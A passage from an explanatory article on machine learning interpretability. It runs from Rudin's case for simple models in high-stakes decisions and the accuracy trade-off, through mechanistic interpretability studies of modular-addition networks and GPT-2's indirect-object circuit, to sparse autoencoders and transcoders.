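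4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

On the Broward County data, the list and COMPAS were similarly accurate, both for people who were arrested again and for people who weren't.

The list also has practical advantages. COMPAS doesn't consider how serious the current crime is, so judges have to allow for that themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know COMPAS omits it. The list leaves it out too, but anyone can see that. Longer questionnaires also lead to more typing errors. If clerks enter each of 130 answers wrongly 1 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, about 73 percent of questionnaires will contain at least one error.

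But COMPAS is a poor example of the black boxes that most post-hoc methods are meant to explain. It is a black box because it is secret. Experts designed it without machine learning, and Rudin says its documentation suggests that it would be interpretable if the company published it. The comparison is good evidence that a free public score can be as accurate as a secret commercial one. It is weaker evidence that simple models can replace large networks, though Rudin also cites two studies in which standard machine learning methods and interpretable models predicted reoffending about equally well.

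### How CORELS finds the list

A person could have written the list without any data, but CORELS selected it from a huge number of possible lists. The program looks for the model f that minimises

(1/n) × (number of training cases f gets wrong) + λ × size(f)

where n is the number of training cases and size(f) is the number of rules. The constant λ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up to make the list one rule shorter. Suppose λ is 0.01 and a list of three rules gets 340 of 1,000 cases wrong. Its total is 0.34 + 0.03 = 0.37. A fourth rule that corrects eight cases would raise the total to 0.332 + 0.04 = 0.372, so the program would leave it out. If the rule corrected twelve cases, the total would fall to 0.368 and the program would add it.

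Older methods choose one condition at a time and never reconsider the whole model. Rudin says they may use 200 conditions where five would be as accurate. Checking every possible list would guarantee finding the best one, but could take until the end of the universe even for a fairly small dataset. CORELS uses theorems to rule out large groups of lists at once. For instance, once it has found a list with a total of 0.37, it can ignore every list of 37 or more rules, because the penalty alone would be at least 0.37. This kind of reasoning, along with fast code, let it find the best list for Broward County in under a minute and prove that no other list had a lower total.

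A related program, RiskSLIM, produces scoring systems like those doctors use. It minimises the logistic regression loss plus a penalty of λ for each input used, and allows only whole-number weights from −10 to 10. One of its models adds or subtracts one point for each of five facts about a person's age and arrest record. A total of 0 means a 26.9 percent risk of arrest within three years, 1 means 50 percent, and 2 means 73.1 percent.

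Limiting the size of a model can also make its accuracy on new cases more predictable. Rudin and Carlson (2019), in *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, give a standard theorem about this. If a developer chooses from a family F of models, then with probability at least 1 − δ every model in the family satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √((ln|F| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

where |F| is the number of models in the family. With 5,000 training cases, a million possible models and δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.041, so the error on new cases is very unlikely to exceed the training error by more than 4.1 percentage points. With 10¹⁰⁰ possible models, the limit is about 15 points. The theorem doesn't guarantee that any model in the small family has a low training error to begin with.

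### What interpretability costs in accuracy

The argument for interpretable models would be much weaker if they made many more mistakes. Caruana's group thought they were often somewhat less accurate, and Lipton warned against giving up accuracy too readily. He thought a simple model might win doctors' trust now but get in the way of better care later, and that some demands for transparency might just reflect institutions' prejudice against new methods.

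Rudin calls the general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth. A well-known chart from DARPA, the American defence research agency, shows accuracy falling as models become easier to explain, and she criticises it because it was not based on data. Her claim is mostly about structured data, meaning tables whose columns have natural meanings. She says logistic regression and rule lists often do about as well on such data as neural networks and large combinations of decision trees.

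Rudin bases her theoretical argument on the Rashomon set, the set of all models that predict nearly as well as the best one. Many different models often fit a finite dataset about equally well, so the set may be large, and a large set probably contains at least one interpretable model. The underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues describe is a problem for developers who want predictable behavior, but Rudin sees the same variety of models as an opportunity to choose a readable one. She presents her argument as a hypothesis, and developers can't use it to determine how large the set is for a given problem.

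Her practical reason is that developers can improve their data once they understand what a model is doing. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results and reprocessing the data helped much more, and the most accurate models were sparse. In a 2018 credit-scoring competition, the organisers asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Interpretable models did just as well as the black boxes, and an additive model won one of the prizes.

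Other researchers' results are more mixed. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites David Hand's earlier finding that simple models often reach more than 90 percent of the predictive power of complex ones on a standard collection of datasets. INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, reports a comparison on nearly 100 classification datasets in which a more explainable model lost no accuracy in almost 70 percent of cases and lost some in the rest.

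*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) showed that how much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model can depend on how accuracy is measured. The researchers trained three kinds of black box and four kinds of interpretable model on two public policy problems. One was to predict which of 1,044 Portuguese students would fail, so that a school could tutor them. The other was to predict which of about 21,600 homes in King County, Washington, would sell for at least $645,000, so that tax assessors could decide which to inspect. Since both services could reach only a quarter of cases, the researchers also measured precision among the top quarter, the share of correct predictions among the 25 percent of cases the model scores highest. The baseline in the table is a dummy classifier.

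| Problem and measure | Best black box | Best interpretable model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, accuracy | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Students, precision in top quarter | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| Homes, accuracy | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Homes, precision in top quarter | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.20 |

The difference in accuracy was tiny for both problems, but the black box was clearly better at choosing which homes to inspect. A quarter of the homes is about 5,400, so the seven-point gap means about 380 more correct choices. A developer who compared only overall accuracy would have missed this difference.

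Billa and colleagues' 2026 benchmark of sixteen interpretable methods helps explain why studies of the trade-off disagree. On the 137 datasets that required predicting a number, the choice of interpretable method mattered a great deal. Explainable boosting machines, a modern kind of generalized additive model, ranked first, with symbolic regression close behind. Ordinary linear regression and the lasso ranked near the bottom. On the 79 yes-or-no datasets, explainable boosting machines had a slight lead, but most of the other methods were hard to tell apart. A study that uses linear regression to represent interpretable models may therefore find a larger loss of accuracy than one that uses additive models.

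Billa and colleagues also found a trade-off among the interpretable models. Adding squares and products of the inputs made the lasso more accurate but gave the reader many more terms to understand. They tested no black boxes, so their benchmark doesn't measure how much accuracy, if any, a developer gives up by choosing an interpretable method. They cite *Challenging the performance-interpretability trade-off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2025), which compares additive models, as strong evidence against that trade-off.

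Meanwhile, black-box models for tabular data have improved. *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark of 51 datasets, scores models by how often they beat each other. A random forest with default settings gets 1,000 points, and a model with a 400-point lead should win 91 percent of comparisons (*TabPFN-3*, 2026). In mid-2025 the leading models, neural networks and boosted trees, scored about 1,500 to 1,570. *TabFM* (2026) reports a score of 1,785 for a network trained in advance and applied to new tables without further tuning. It won most comparisons with every rival, including systems that spent four hours combining models for each dataset.

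These scores show how often a model wins but not by how much. A model whose error was a tenth of a percent lower on every dataset would win every time, so the ranking can't show how much accuracy a hospital would lose by using an additive model. The ranking still affects Rudin's argument, because she defines the Rashomon set as the models whose accuracy is close to that of boosted trees. If pre-trained networks keep getting better, a model will have to be more accurate to count as nearly the best, and fewer of the models that qualify may be readable.

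Accuracy on a fixed dataset also isn't the only thing that matters to a model's users. Fazelpour argues in *Disciplining deliberation* that a formal trade-off between accuracy and interpretability does not directly imply a conflict between the values behind them. With COMPAS, for example, typing errors and judges' mistaken beliefs about what the score includes could make decisions worse without affecting the model's measured accuracy.

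### When models only appear to be interpretable

Rudin's proposal also depends on people understanding the models that developers call interpretable. Bell and colleagues tested this with 168 people who worked in education and 168 who worked in real estate. Participants saw a summary of a model, predicted its output for one student or home, and named its most important input. On average, they did no better with decision trees and linear models than with black boxes, and they found the interpretable models more confusing. Many people who saw a tree assumed that the question at the top was the most important. The overall results agree with the earlier experiments on apartment prices, where showing people a formula didn't help them use it. But participants did each task only once per model, and some misunderstood what they were being asked when they had to name the most important input.

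A model may also be less readable than its developers believe. In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) point out that designers often constrain only part of a neural network and leave the rest a black box. They cite Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg, who argued that researchers should check claims of inherent interpretability before accepting them.

Their main example is attention, a component that combines a network's internal representations of the words in a text by giving each one a weight. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so researchers often took them to show how much each word mattered. In the older networks that Madsen and colleagues discuss, another component first reads the text in order, and the representation at each word can include information from earlier words. For a simple invented case, let "not" have the value −3 and "good"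 the value 1, and let the representation at each word be the running total, so that the two representations are −3 and −2. If attention gives them weights of 0.01 and 0.99, the output is

0.01 × (−3) + 0.99 × (−2) = −2.01

The word "not" is part of both representations and contributes −3 to the output, while "good" contributes only 0.99. A reader who saw only the weights would think that "good" had determined the output and "not" had hardly mattered. The weights correctly describe how the network combines its representations, but it is a mistake to treat each representation as a single word.

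Some networks have the same problem at a larger scale. Neural modular networks answer a question by running a readable program, such as one that finds certain items in a text, filters them and returns the largest number. Each step is a neural network, and little guarantees that the step called "filter" does any filtering.

Rudin's own example of an interpretable image classifier is open to a similar objection. It identifies a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training images, such as the head or throat of a clay-colored sparrow, and adding up the similarities. Trained versions of it were about as accurate as the networks they started from. Rudin says that its explanations are the model's actual computations, and this is true of the final sum. A user can see that a resemblance to the sparrow's head raised the score. But ordinary network layers produce the representations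 being compared, so the user doesn't learn why the two heads scored as similar.

Newer designs also need to be tested for interpretability. *XNNTab* (2025) describes a neural network for tabular data that its developers call interpretable. In their tests, it was more accurate than simpler interpretable models on nearly every dataset and came close to the black boxes. These results support the claim about accuracy, but researchers would still have to test whether people can understand the network's internal features.

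### Systems that start from a pre-trained model

Many organisations don't train a model from scratch. Madsen and colleagues report that companies mostly use post-hoc explanations, even for loans and insurance, because they lack the staff to design interpretable models. These companies can use a basic decision tree, which Madsen and colleagues think is not competitive, or adapt a general-purpose model, such as a language model that another company has trained. A company that adapts an existing network can't choose an interpretable form for it. Supporters of interpretable models reply that this is a bad industry habit and shouldn't determine what researchers study.

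Rudin's advice is most useful for decisions about loans, bail or hospital admission when those decisions are based on a table of facts. Her examples offer little help with a task like summarising medical notes, where the inputs are not columns with natural meanings.

Madsen and colleagues argue that people need to understand these systems even when tests show that they are accurate and fair, because a fairness test measures only the attributes its designers thought of. They cite hiring software that rejected applicants for a clerk's job because they hadn't mentioned floor-buffing, a way of cleaning floors. Nobody would have thought to test for that. The example supports inspecting a system, though a good post-hoc explanation might have been enough to reveal the fault.

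Rudin proposes two rules for high-stakes decisions. The first would forbid organisations from using a black box when an interpretable model performs equally well, but would still allow black boxes wherever they predict better, however small the advantage. The second, which she calls weaker, would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task, so the public could at least see how large that advantage is.

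## Reverse engineering a small network

Rudin advises developers to avoid models that need explaining. Other researchers take a trained network and try to work out from its weights which algorithm it runs. This is circuit analysis, and its practitioners call their field mechanistic interpretability.

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) described the approach in *Zoom In* while working at OpenAI on InceptionV1, an image classifier. They proposed studying single units and weights as a biologist studies cells. They defined a feature as a direction in a layer's activations, which is a weighted combination of units and often just one unit. They defined a circuit as a set of features and the weights that connect them. They also suspected that similar features and circuits form in different networks, but called their evidence anecdotal.

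Their work on curve detectors shows the procedure. Some units in an early layer seemed to respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, each unit to a different orientation. When the researchers adjusted images to raise a unit's activity, they got curves. Photographs that activated the unit strongly also contained curves, and when they rotated such a photograph, the unit's activity faded while the unit for the next orientation became active. They then examined the weights feeding these units. A five-by-five grid of weights connects each simpler curve detector in an earlier layer to a later one. When the two have the same orientation, the positive weights lie along a curve of the shape the later unit detects, so that unit responds to short pieces of curve arranged along a longer one. The weights from earlier detectors with the opposite orientation are negative.

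To test this account, the researchers set all the weights by hand to carry out the algorithm they had described, and the result behaved much like the original. They argued that claims about circuits are falsifiable, because anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. But they did not know what many of the smaller weights did, and they could not rule out that rare images of another kind also activate the units.

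Other units were harder to describe. One responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. A connection between two units with five meanings each has 25 possible interpretations.

Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, summarise the procedure as a cycle of decomposition, description and validation. Researchers split the network into parts, propose what each part does and test the proposal, for example by intervening on the network. If the test fails, they revise the parts or the proposal and start again.

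### Addition on a circle

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) applies this procedure to a whole network. The network's only task was to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For example, 60 + 70 = 130, so the answer is 17. Hours on a clock add the same way, with 12 in place of 113, so five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock.

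The network was a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models. It converted each input number into a list of 128 values, called an embedding. Four attention heads combined these lists, a layer of 512 units processed the result, and a final step gave each of the 113 possible answers a score. The researchers trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the others until about 10,000 passes through the data, when its accuracy on them rose in a delayed jump called grokking.

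Nanda and colleagues found that the network places the numbers around a circle and adds their angles. For a frequency k, the number n goes to the angle wn, where w = 2πk/113. Adding 113 to a number adds k full turns to its angle, so a sum and its remainder after division by 113 land at the same point on the circle.

The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, and combines two angles with the standard identities:

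cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

With k = 14, the number 60 is at 156.1 degrees, where the cosine is −0.914 and the sine is 0.405. The number 70 is at 242.1 degrees, where the cosine is −0.468 and the sine is −0.884. The identities give a cosine of 0.79 and a sine of 0.62 for the sum. These are the cosine and sine of 38.2 degrees, which is the position of 17 on this circle.

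To find out which number is at that position, the network gives each candidate answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

The score is 1 for the right answer and lower for every other candidate, but at k = 14 a candidate that is wrong by 8 still scores 0.998. The network therefore adds the scores for five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). All five scores are highest at the right answer and mostly differ from one another elsewhere.

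| Candidate for 60 + 70 | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (right) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.0 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −2.0 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.4 |
| 33 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.6 |

No wrong answer gets a higher total than 33 does. The table weights the five waves equally, but the network weights frequencies 42 and 52 about one and a half times as heavily as the others.

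The identities require products, but an ordinary layer only adds up weighted inputs. The attention heads do some of the multiplication, because they multiply lists by weights and both depend on the input. In two of the heads, the weight is roughly 0.5 plus a wave of one frequency, and the list it multiplies consists mostly of waves of the same frequency. The other two heads mainly make the waves larger.

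### Evidence from the weights and from ablation

The researchers found this algorithm with a Fourier transform, which breaks a list of values down into waves. They could not have identified it from the network's answers alone, because any correct method of addition would produce the same answers. A list of 113 values can contain waves of 56 frequencies. The embeddings contained only six to any significant degree, and later parts of the network used five of them. The matrix that converts the activity of the 512 units into scores consisted almost entirely of the cosines and sines of those five frequencies. The remainder had less than 0.55 percent of the matrix's magnitude.

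The ten waves in this matrix correspond to ten directions in the activity of the units. If the account is right, the activity along each direction should follow one of the identities. For the cosine at frequency 14, the researchers measured

44.6 cos(wa) cos(wb) − 43.6 sin(wa) sin(wb)

The identity requires the two coefficients to be equal, and they nearly are. Across the ten directions, a single wave in a + b explained between 93 and 98 percent of the variation. For 433 of the 512 individual units, a short formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency explained more than 85 percent of the variation in the unit's activity.

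Nanda and colleagues then tested the account by ablation. The table shows how each ablation affected the loss. Guessing at random among 113 answers would give a loss of 4.73.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 units with their formulas | 0.00000025 |
| Keep only the ten directions in the units' activity | 0.00000012 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the scores | 0.00000007 |
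| Remove the ten directions from the units' activity | 5.27 |

The last row is the strongest evidence, because without these directions the network does worse than chance. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores also raised the loss significantly, while removing any other frequency did no harm. The small improvements suggest that the discarded parts were mostly noise.

The formula, a sum of five cosine waves, approximates the network. It explains 95 percent of the variation in the network's scores, and replacing the scores with the formula's values lowers the loss. Rudin argued that a perfect explanation makes the original model unnecessary. Here the formula could do the network's job, although adding two numbers requires neither.

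### The network under Lipton's tests

The network is not simulatable, because one prediction takes roughly a quarter of a million multiplications, or about a month of work at ten seconds each. A person with a printed table of sines and cosines could run the recovered formula by hand in a little over three hours, since it takes about 1,150 multiplications. Someone who knows only that the network adds modulo 113 can predict nearly all of its answers in seconds, and so would do almost perfectly on Hase and Bansal's forward test without knowing anything about circles.

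In its original form the network is not decomposable either. A single entry in an embedding has no plain meaning, and the activity of a single unit forms a rippling pattern over all pairs of inputs. Researchers can give the parts meanings by expressing them as waves, so that one direction stands for the cosine of the summed angle at frequency 14, for example. Lipton's definition requires a meaning for each parameter and calculation, whereas this description gives meanings to combinations of them. It also leaves out the 79 units that no single-frequency formula fitted well.

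Nanda and colleagues used two versions of the loss to track how the network changed during training. Restricted loss keeps only the waves in a + b at the five key frequencies, so it measures how well the circle method works on its own. Excluded loss removes the key frequencies and is computed on the training pairs, so it measures how much the network still relies on memorization.

The researchers used these measures to divide training into three phases. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training pairs. Between 1,400 and 9,400, it built the circuit, although its performance on new pairs hardly changed. From 9,400 to 14,000, it lost its memorised answers and its performance on new pairs jumped. The researchers attribute the last two phases to weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, because the circuit solves the task with smaller weights than memorisation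 does. Without weight decay or some other form of regularisation, their networks never learned the general method.

But this falls well short of the guarantee Lipton asked for. The researchers could not predict when the jump would occur. They trained four more networks that differed only in the random seed, and all four used the circle method but with different frequencies. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, and another used 40, 44 and 53. The networks memorised the training pairs in about the same time but reached the later phases at different times.

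### Later networks and a disagreement

Other researchers have found the same method in different kinds of network. *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks* (2025) finds it in a recurrent network, which reads its inputs one after another, and confirms by editing the weights that the network's accuracy depends on the frequencies. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers* (2024) tests whether networks whose weights can take only two or three values are easier to interpret. These networks learned similar algorithms but were, if anything, harder to analyse because their activity contained more noise.

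*Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) points out that not every operation in modular arithmetic has a known formula that researchers can look for in the weights. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) extends modular addition to sums of up to five numbers, and says that fully understanding how transformers do modular addition is still a challenge, especially in theory.

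The most instructive disagreement is about small networks that researchers trained to combine rearrangements of five objects. There are 120 such rearrangements, and doing any two in sequence has the same effect as a single one, which the network must identify. Mathematicians call such a system a group, and addition modulo 113 is another example.

In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda concluded that the networks represent each rearrangement as a matrix and multiply the matrices. This generalises the circle method, because a rotation can also be written as a matrix. In 2024, Stander and colleagues studied the same task and network design and described a different algorithm. In their account, a unit checks, for example, whether the combined rearrangement moves the second object to fourth place. If it doesn't, the unit raises the scores of all the answers that don't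 either.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both groups had observed something true of the units, but neither had explained how the units work together. According to Wu and colleagues, a network learns a small set of vectors, and multiplying them by any of the matrices only reorders the set. In the main example, the set is five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. A complete circuit has a unit for every ordered pair of vectors, so this one needs 25 units. This explains why networks in the earlier work learned one kind of four-dimensional matrix much more often than another. The rarer kind needs at least ten vectors, and so at least 100 units.

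Stander's group had supported its account with interventions on the network. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on a network they knew the account could not fit, and got results in the same direction. They concluded that interventions can refute an explanation but may give only weak support to one that survives them.

### Proofs as a measure of understanding

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed a stricter test, which is to turn an interpretation into a proof that the network is right on at least a certain share of inputs. Anyone can prove how accurate a small network is by running it on every possible input, but someone who understands the network should be able to skip most of that work. Gross and colleagues therefore judge an interpretation by the proof's length, estimated from the number of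 arithmetic operations, and by its tightness, meaning how close the guaranteed accuracy comes to the real accuracy.

The researchers trained 151 one-layer transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks' average accuracy was 99.92 percent. They give each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, and copy whichever number gets the most attention. The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies that used this explanation to different degrees. The table shows three of them.

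| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Treat the network as three separate paths | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the full interpretation | about 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof uses the network's structure to cover every input by checking a much smaller set of sequences. The third also uses the finding that attention depends almost entirely on the size of each number. The third proof's guarantee is looser because a proof must assume the worst about whatever the interpretation leaves out. Proofs that relied on this finding generally gave better guarantees for networks in which the finding was more nearly true.

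Wu and colleagues applied the test to the competing accounts of rearrangement. Their program builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly and measures how far the real network can depart from it. If the right answer for one input leads by 10 points in the idealised network, and the departures can reduce that lead by at most 6, the real network must also give the right answer. If they could reduce it by 12, the input would not count toward the guarantee. A wrong explanation can therefore make the guarantee cover fewer inputs, but it can't make the guarantee false.

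The account based on sets of vectors guaranteed an average accuracy of 50.4 percent across 100 networks, in a third of the time it took to try every input. The guarantee was near 100 percent for roughly half the networks and zero for most of the others. When the researchers inspected the failures, they found that many of those networks did not fit their explanation, for instance because some pairs of vectors were missing. Among the 55 networks without such faults, the average guarantee was 91.7 percent. The proofs revealed mismatches that the earlier observations could not, since all 100 networks fitted what both previous groups had reported.

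The explanation from Stander's group yielded no guarantee for any network. Wu and colleagues caution that translating an explanation into a proof involves choices, and that their assumptions may have been too pessimistic. They think a tight guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, but a poor one is not strong evidence against it.

Two 2025 papers by Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi, who had worked on the rearrangement study, address what such tests should measure. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* distinguishes an explanation that gives the same outputs as the network from one whose intermediate steps also match the network's activations, layer by layer. For Nanda's network, adding the numbers and taking the remainder is an explanation of the first kind, and the circle method comes much closer to the second. *Evaluating Explanations* recommends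 using compact proofs to grade any explanation of a network's mechanism for accuracy and simplicity together.

Gross and colleagues found an obstacle to using proofs on larger networks. The attention calculation in their networks multiplies several matrices, each equal to a simple matrix plus a small error. In practice these errors do not build up, but the researchers had no short explanation of why, so the proof had to assume that they combine in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude too large, which made the guarantee worthless. The researchers expect the same problem in networks with more layers, and suggest that proofs may have to give way to estimates of how errors typically combine.

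## Reverse engineering language models

Nanda and colleagues studied a network that did one task, and they already knew the mathematics it had to carry out. A language model uses the same weights for an enormous range of tasks, most of which have no formula to look for. Researchers can pick a narrow behavior and search for the parts of the model that produce it, or they can first break the whole model into readable parts and then study particular behaviors.

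### Finding the indirect object

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, took the narrow approach with GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. They studied sentences that mention two people, such as Mary and John going to a store, and then break off after a clause like "John gave a drink to". The model should continue with the indirect object, "Mary". The model scores every possible next token, and they measured the logit difference, which is the right name's score minus the other name's. Across 100,000 sentences it averaged 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one. The model preferred the right name 99.3 percent of the time.

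A person could solve the task by listing the names, dropping any that occurs twice and giving the one that remains. Wang and colleagues concluded that GPT-2 does roughly this with a circuit of 26 heads. They found the heads by working backward from the output with a technique they call path patching. They ran the model on a sentence, but replaced what one head sent to one later part of the model with what it would have sent if the sentence had contained three unrelated names. A sharp fall in the logit difference meant that the connection mattered.

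Three heads near the end of the network copy a name to the output. On average, these name movers gave 59 percent of their attention to the right name. When the researchers simulated one of them attending to a name, that name was among the five tokens the head favored most in over 95 percent of cases, compared with under 20 percent for an average head. Four earlier heads keep the name movers from attending to "John". They attend mainly to the second "John" and pass on the name and where it first occurred. The position mattered more than the name. Still earlier heads detect the repetition by attending from the second "John" either to the first or to the word just after the first. Two more heads lower the score of the right name, and the researchers speculated that this protects the model from heavy penalties when it is wrong.

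To test the circuit, they replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output on sentences with three unrelated names. This removes information about which name is repeated but keeps information about grammar. The logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit reproduced 87 percent of the full model's logit difference.

When the researchers disabled all the name movers, the logit difference dropped by only 5 percent, because other heads started copying the name. They identified eight of these backup heads. A circuit could therefore reproduce the behavior and still leave out heads that the model can use for it. To check for this, they added a completeness test, which removes the same heads from the circuit and the full model and compares how the two behave. The circuit passed when they chose the heads at random or removed a whole class at once. But when they searched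 for the heads whose removal made the two differ most, they found a gap of 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a weakness. If the model relies on repetition to rule out a name, repeating both names should confuse it. When they added a sentence that mentioned Mary again, the model preferred the wrong name 23 percent of the time, compared with 0.4 percent when the added sentence mentioned John instead. They concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit. They also left out the layers of ordinary units between the attention layers, although the model cannot do the task if all of these layers except the first are disabled.

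### What later tests did to the claim

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the 87 percent figure depends on how Wang and colleagues disabled the rest of the model. They repeated the test with small changes. Scores were lower when they replaced a head's output with its output on another sentence instead of an average, and much higher when they disabled single connections instead of whole heads. In the version that Miller and colleagues think best represents Wang and colleagues' hypothesis, the median was well over 100 percent, meaning the circuit favored the right name more strongly than the full model did.

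The score also depends on whether one averages across sentences before or after computing percentages. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. The averages are equal, so averaging first gives a score of 100 percent. Computing a percentage for each sentence first gives 75 and 200, which average 137.5. On real sentences, the percentages varied so widely that Miller and colleagues described the circuit as accurate on average but not for many single sentences.

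Miller and colleagues do not think there is always one right way to run the test. Replacing outputs with their averages over sentences with other names preserves the information that a name should come next, so the circuit need not include the parts that compute this. Setting the outputs to zero would destroy that information, so the circuit would have to include those parts. The choice of ablation therefore helps determine which task the circuit has to do.

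Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the circuit on sentences that mention Mary two or three times. The algorithm, which drops repeated names, should fail on these sentences because they also repeat John's name. The table shows the average logit differences.

| Sentences | Full model | Circuit | Circuit as share of full model |
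|---|---|---|---|
| Mary once, as in the original study | 3.48 | 3.12 | 90% |
| Mary twice | 2.12 | 2.72 | 129% |
| Mary three times | 1.23 | 3.17 | 259% |

The circuit did better than the model it was supposed to explain because of how it was tested. In the original study, the heads that detect repetition had relied only on the second "John", so the test cut them off from every other word. In longer sentences, the circuit could therefore detect only that John was repeated, so it always avoided John. In the full model, one of the heads that steer the name movers splits its attention between the second "John" and the second "Mary".

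When Nainani and colleagues searched for new circuits for the longer sentences, however, they found all the same heads, with some added connections. The new circuits shared 92 and 85 percent of their connections with the original. Automated searches also mostly support the choice of heads. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) reports "significant but not perfect agreement" with Wang and colleagues. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) also reports close agreement, but finds that the mechanism differs subtly depending on which name comes first. The evidence is therefore good that these heads perform the task, but much weaker that the three-step algorithm describes how the model handles sentences outside the original templates.

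### Why one unit has several meanings

An attention head is a large part that may do different jobs on different texts. Single units are smaller, but many of them respond to unrelated things. One unit in an image classifier, for example, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers think this happens partly because of superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has units by spreading each concept over several units.

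Suppose a layer with two units has to represent three concepts. French text gives the units the values (1, 0), a contract gives (0, 1) and an article about baseball gives (0.6, 0.8). The first unit is active for French and baseball, and the second for contracts and baseball, so neither has a single meaning. But the two values together identify the concept, as long as only one concept is present at a time.

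A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the concepts from the units' values. It is a small network trained to reproduce a layer's activations after first describing them with a few active features, chosen from a list much longer than the number of units. In a common version, the calculation has two steps:

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

The first step encodes the layer's activations x as a list of feature values f. ReLU changes negative numbers to zero, which is how most features come to be inactive. The second step decodes the features into x̂, an approximation of the original activations. The matrices W_enc and W_dec and the constants b_enc and b_dec are parameters. Training adjusts them to minimise

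‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the feature values)

The first term is the reconstruction error, the sum of the squared differences between x and x̂. The second penalizes the use of many features, and λ sets the strength of the penalty.

An autoencoder for the invented layer could have three features. With x₁ and x₂ as the values of the two units, the encoder is

French = ReLU(x₁ − 0.8x₂)

contract = ReLU(x₂ − 1.4x₁)

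baseball = ReLU(2.5x₁ + 2.5x₂ − 2.5)

The decoder multiplies each feature's value by that concept's pair of numbers and adds up the results. For an article about baseball, only the third feature is active, with a value of 1. The decoder returns (0.6, 0.8), so the reconstruction error is zero. If a contract in French gives the units (1, 1), the encoder returns 0.2 for French, 0 for contracts and 2.5 for baseball. The decoder then returns (1.7, 2), and the error is 0.49 + 1 = 1.49. A researcher reading the features would think the text was mostly about baseball. The method works best when few concepts are present at once. The reconstruction error can reveal that something is missing, but not what it is.

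Training does not require features to be meaningful to people. Researchers find out what a feature stands for by reading the texts that activate it most, then label it.

### From features to a graph

A sparse autoencoder describes what a layer represents but not how the network computes it. A transcoder receives what goes into a layer of units and learns to predict what comes out, so it can stand in for the layer. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, built a method on transcoders at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Their transcoders are cross-layer, meaning that a feature reads the activations at one layer and can contribute to the output of that layer and all later ones:

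aₗ = JumpReLU(Eₗ xₗ)

ŷₗ = D₁ₗ a₁ + D₂ₗ a₂ + … + Dₗₗ aₗ

Here xₗ is the information that reaches layer l, aₗ is the list of feature values at that layer, and ŷₗ is the predicted output of its units. The matrices E and D are learned. JumpReLU sets any value below a threshold to zero. As with the autoencoder, training minimises the squared error, summed over all layers, plus a penalty for active features.

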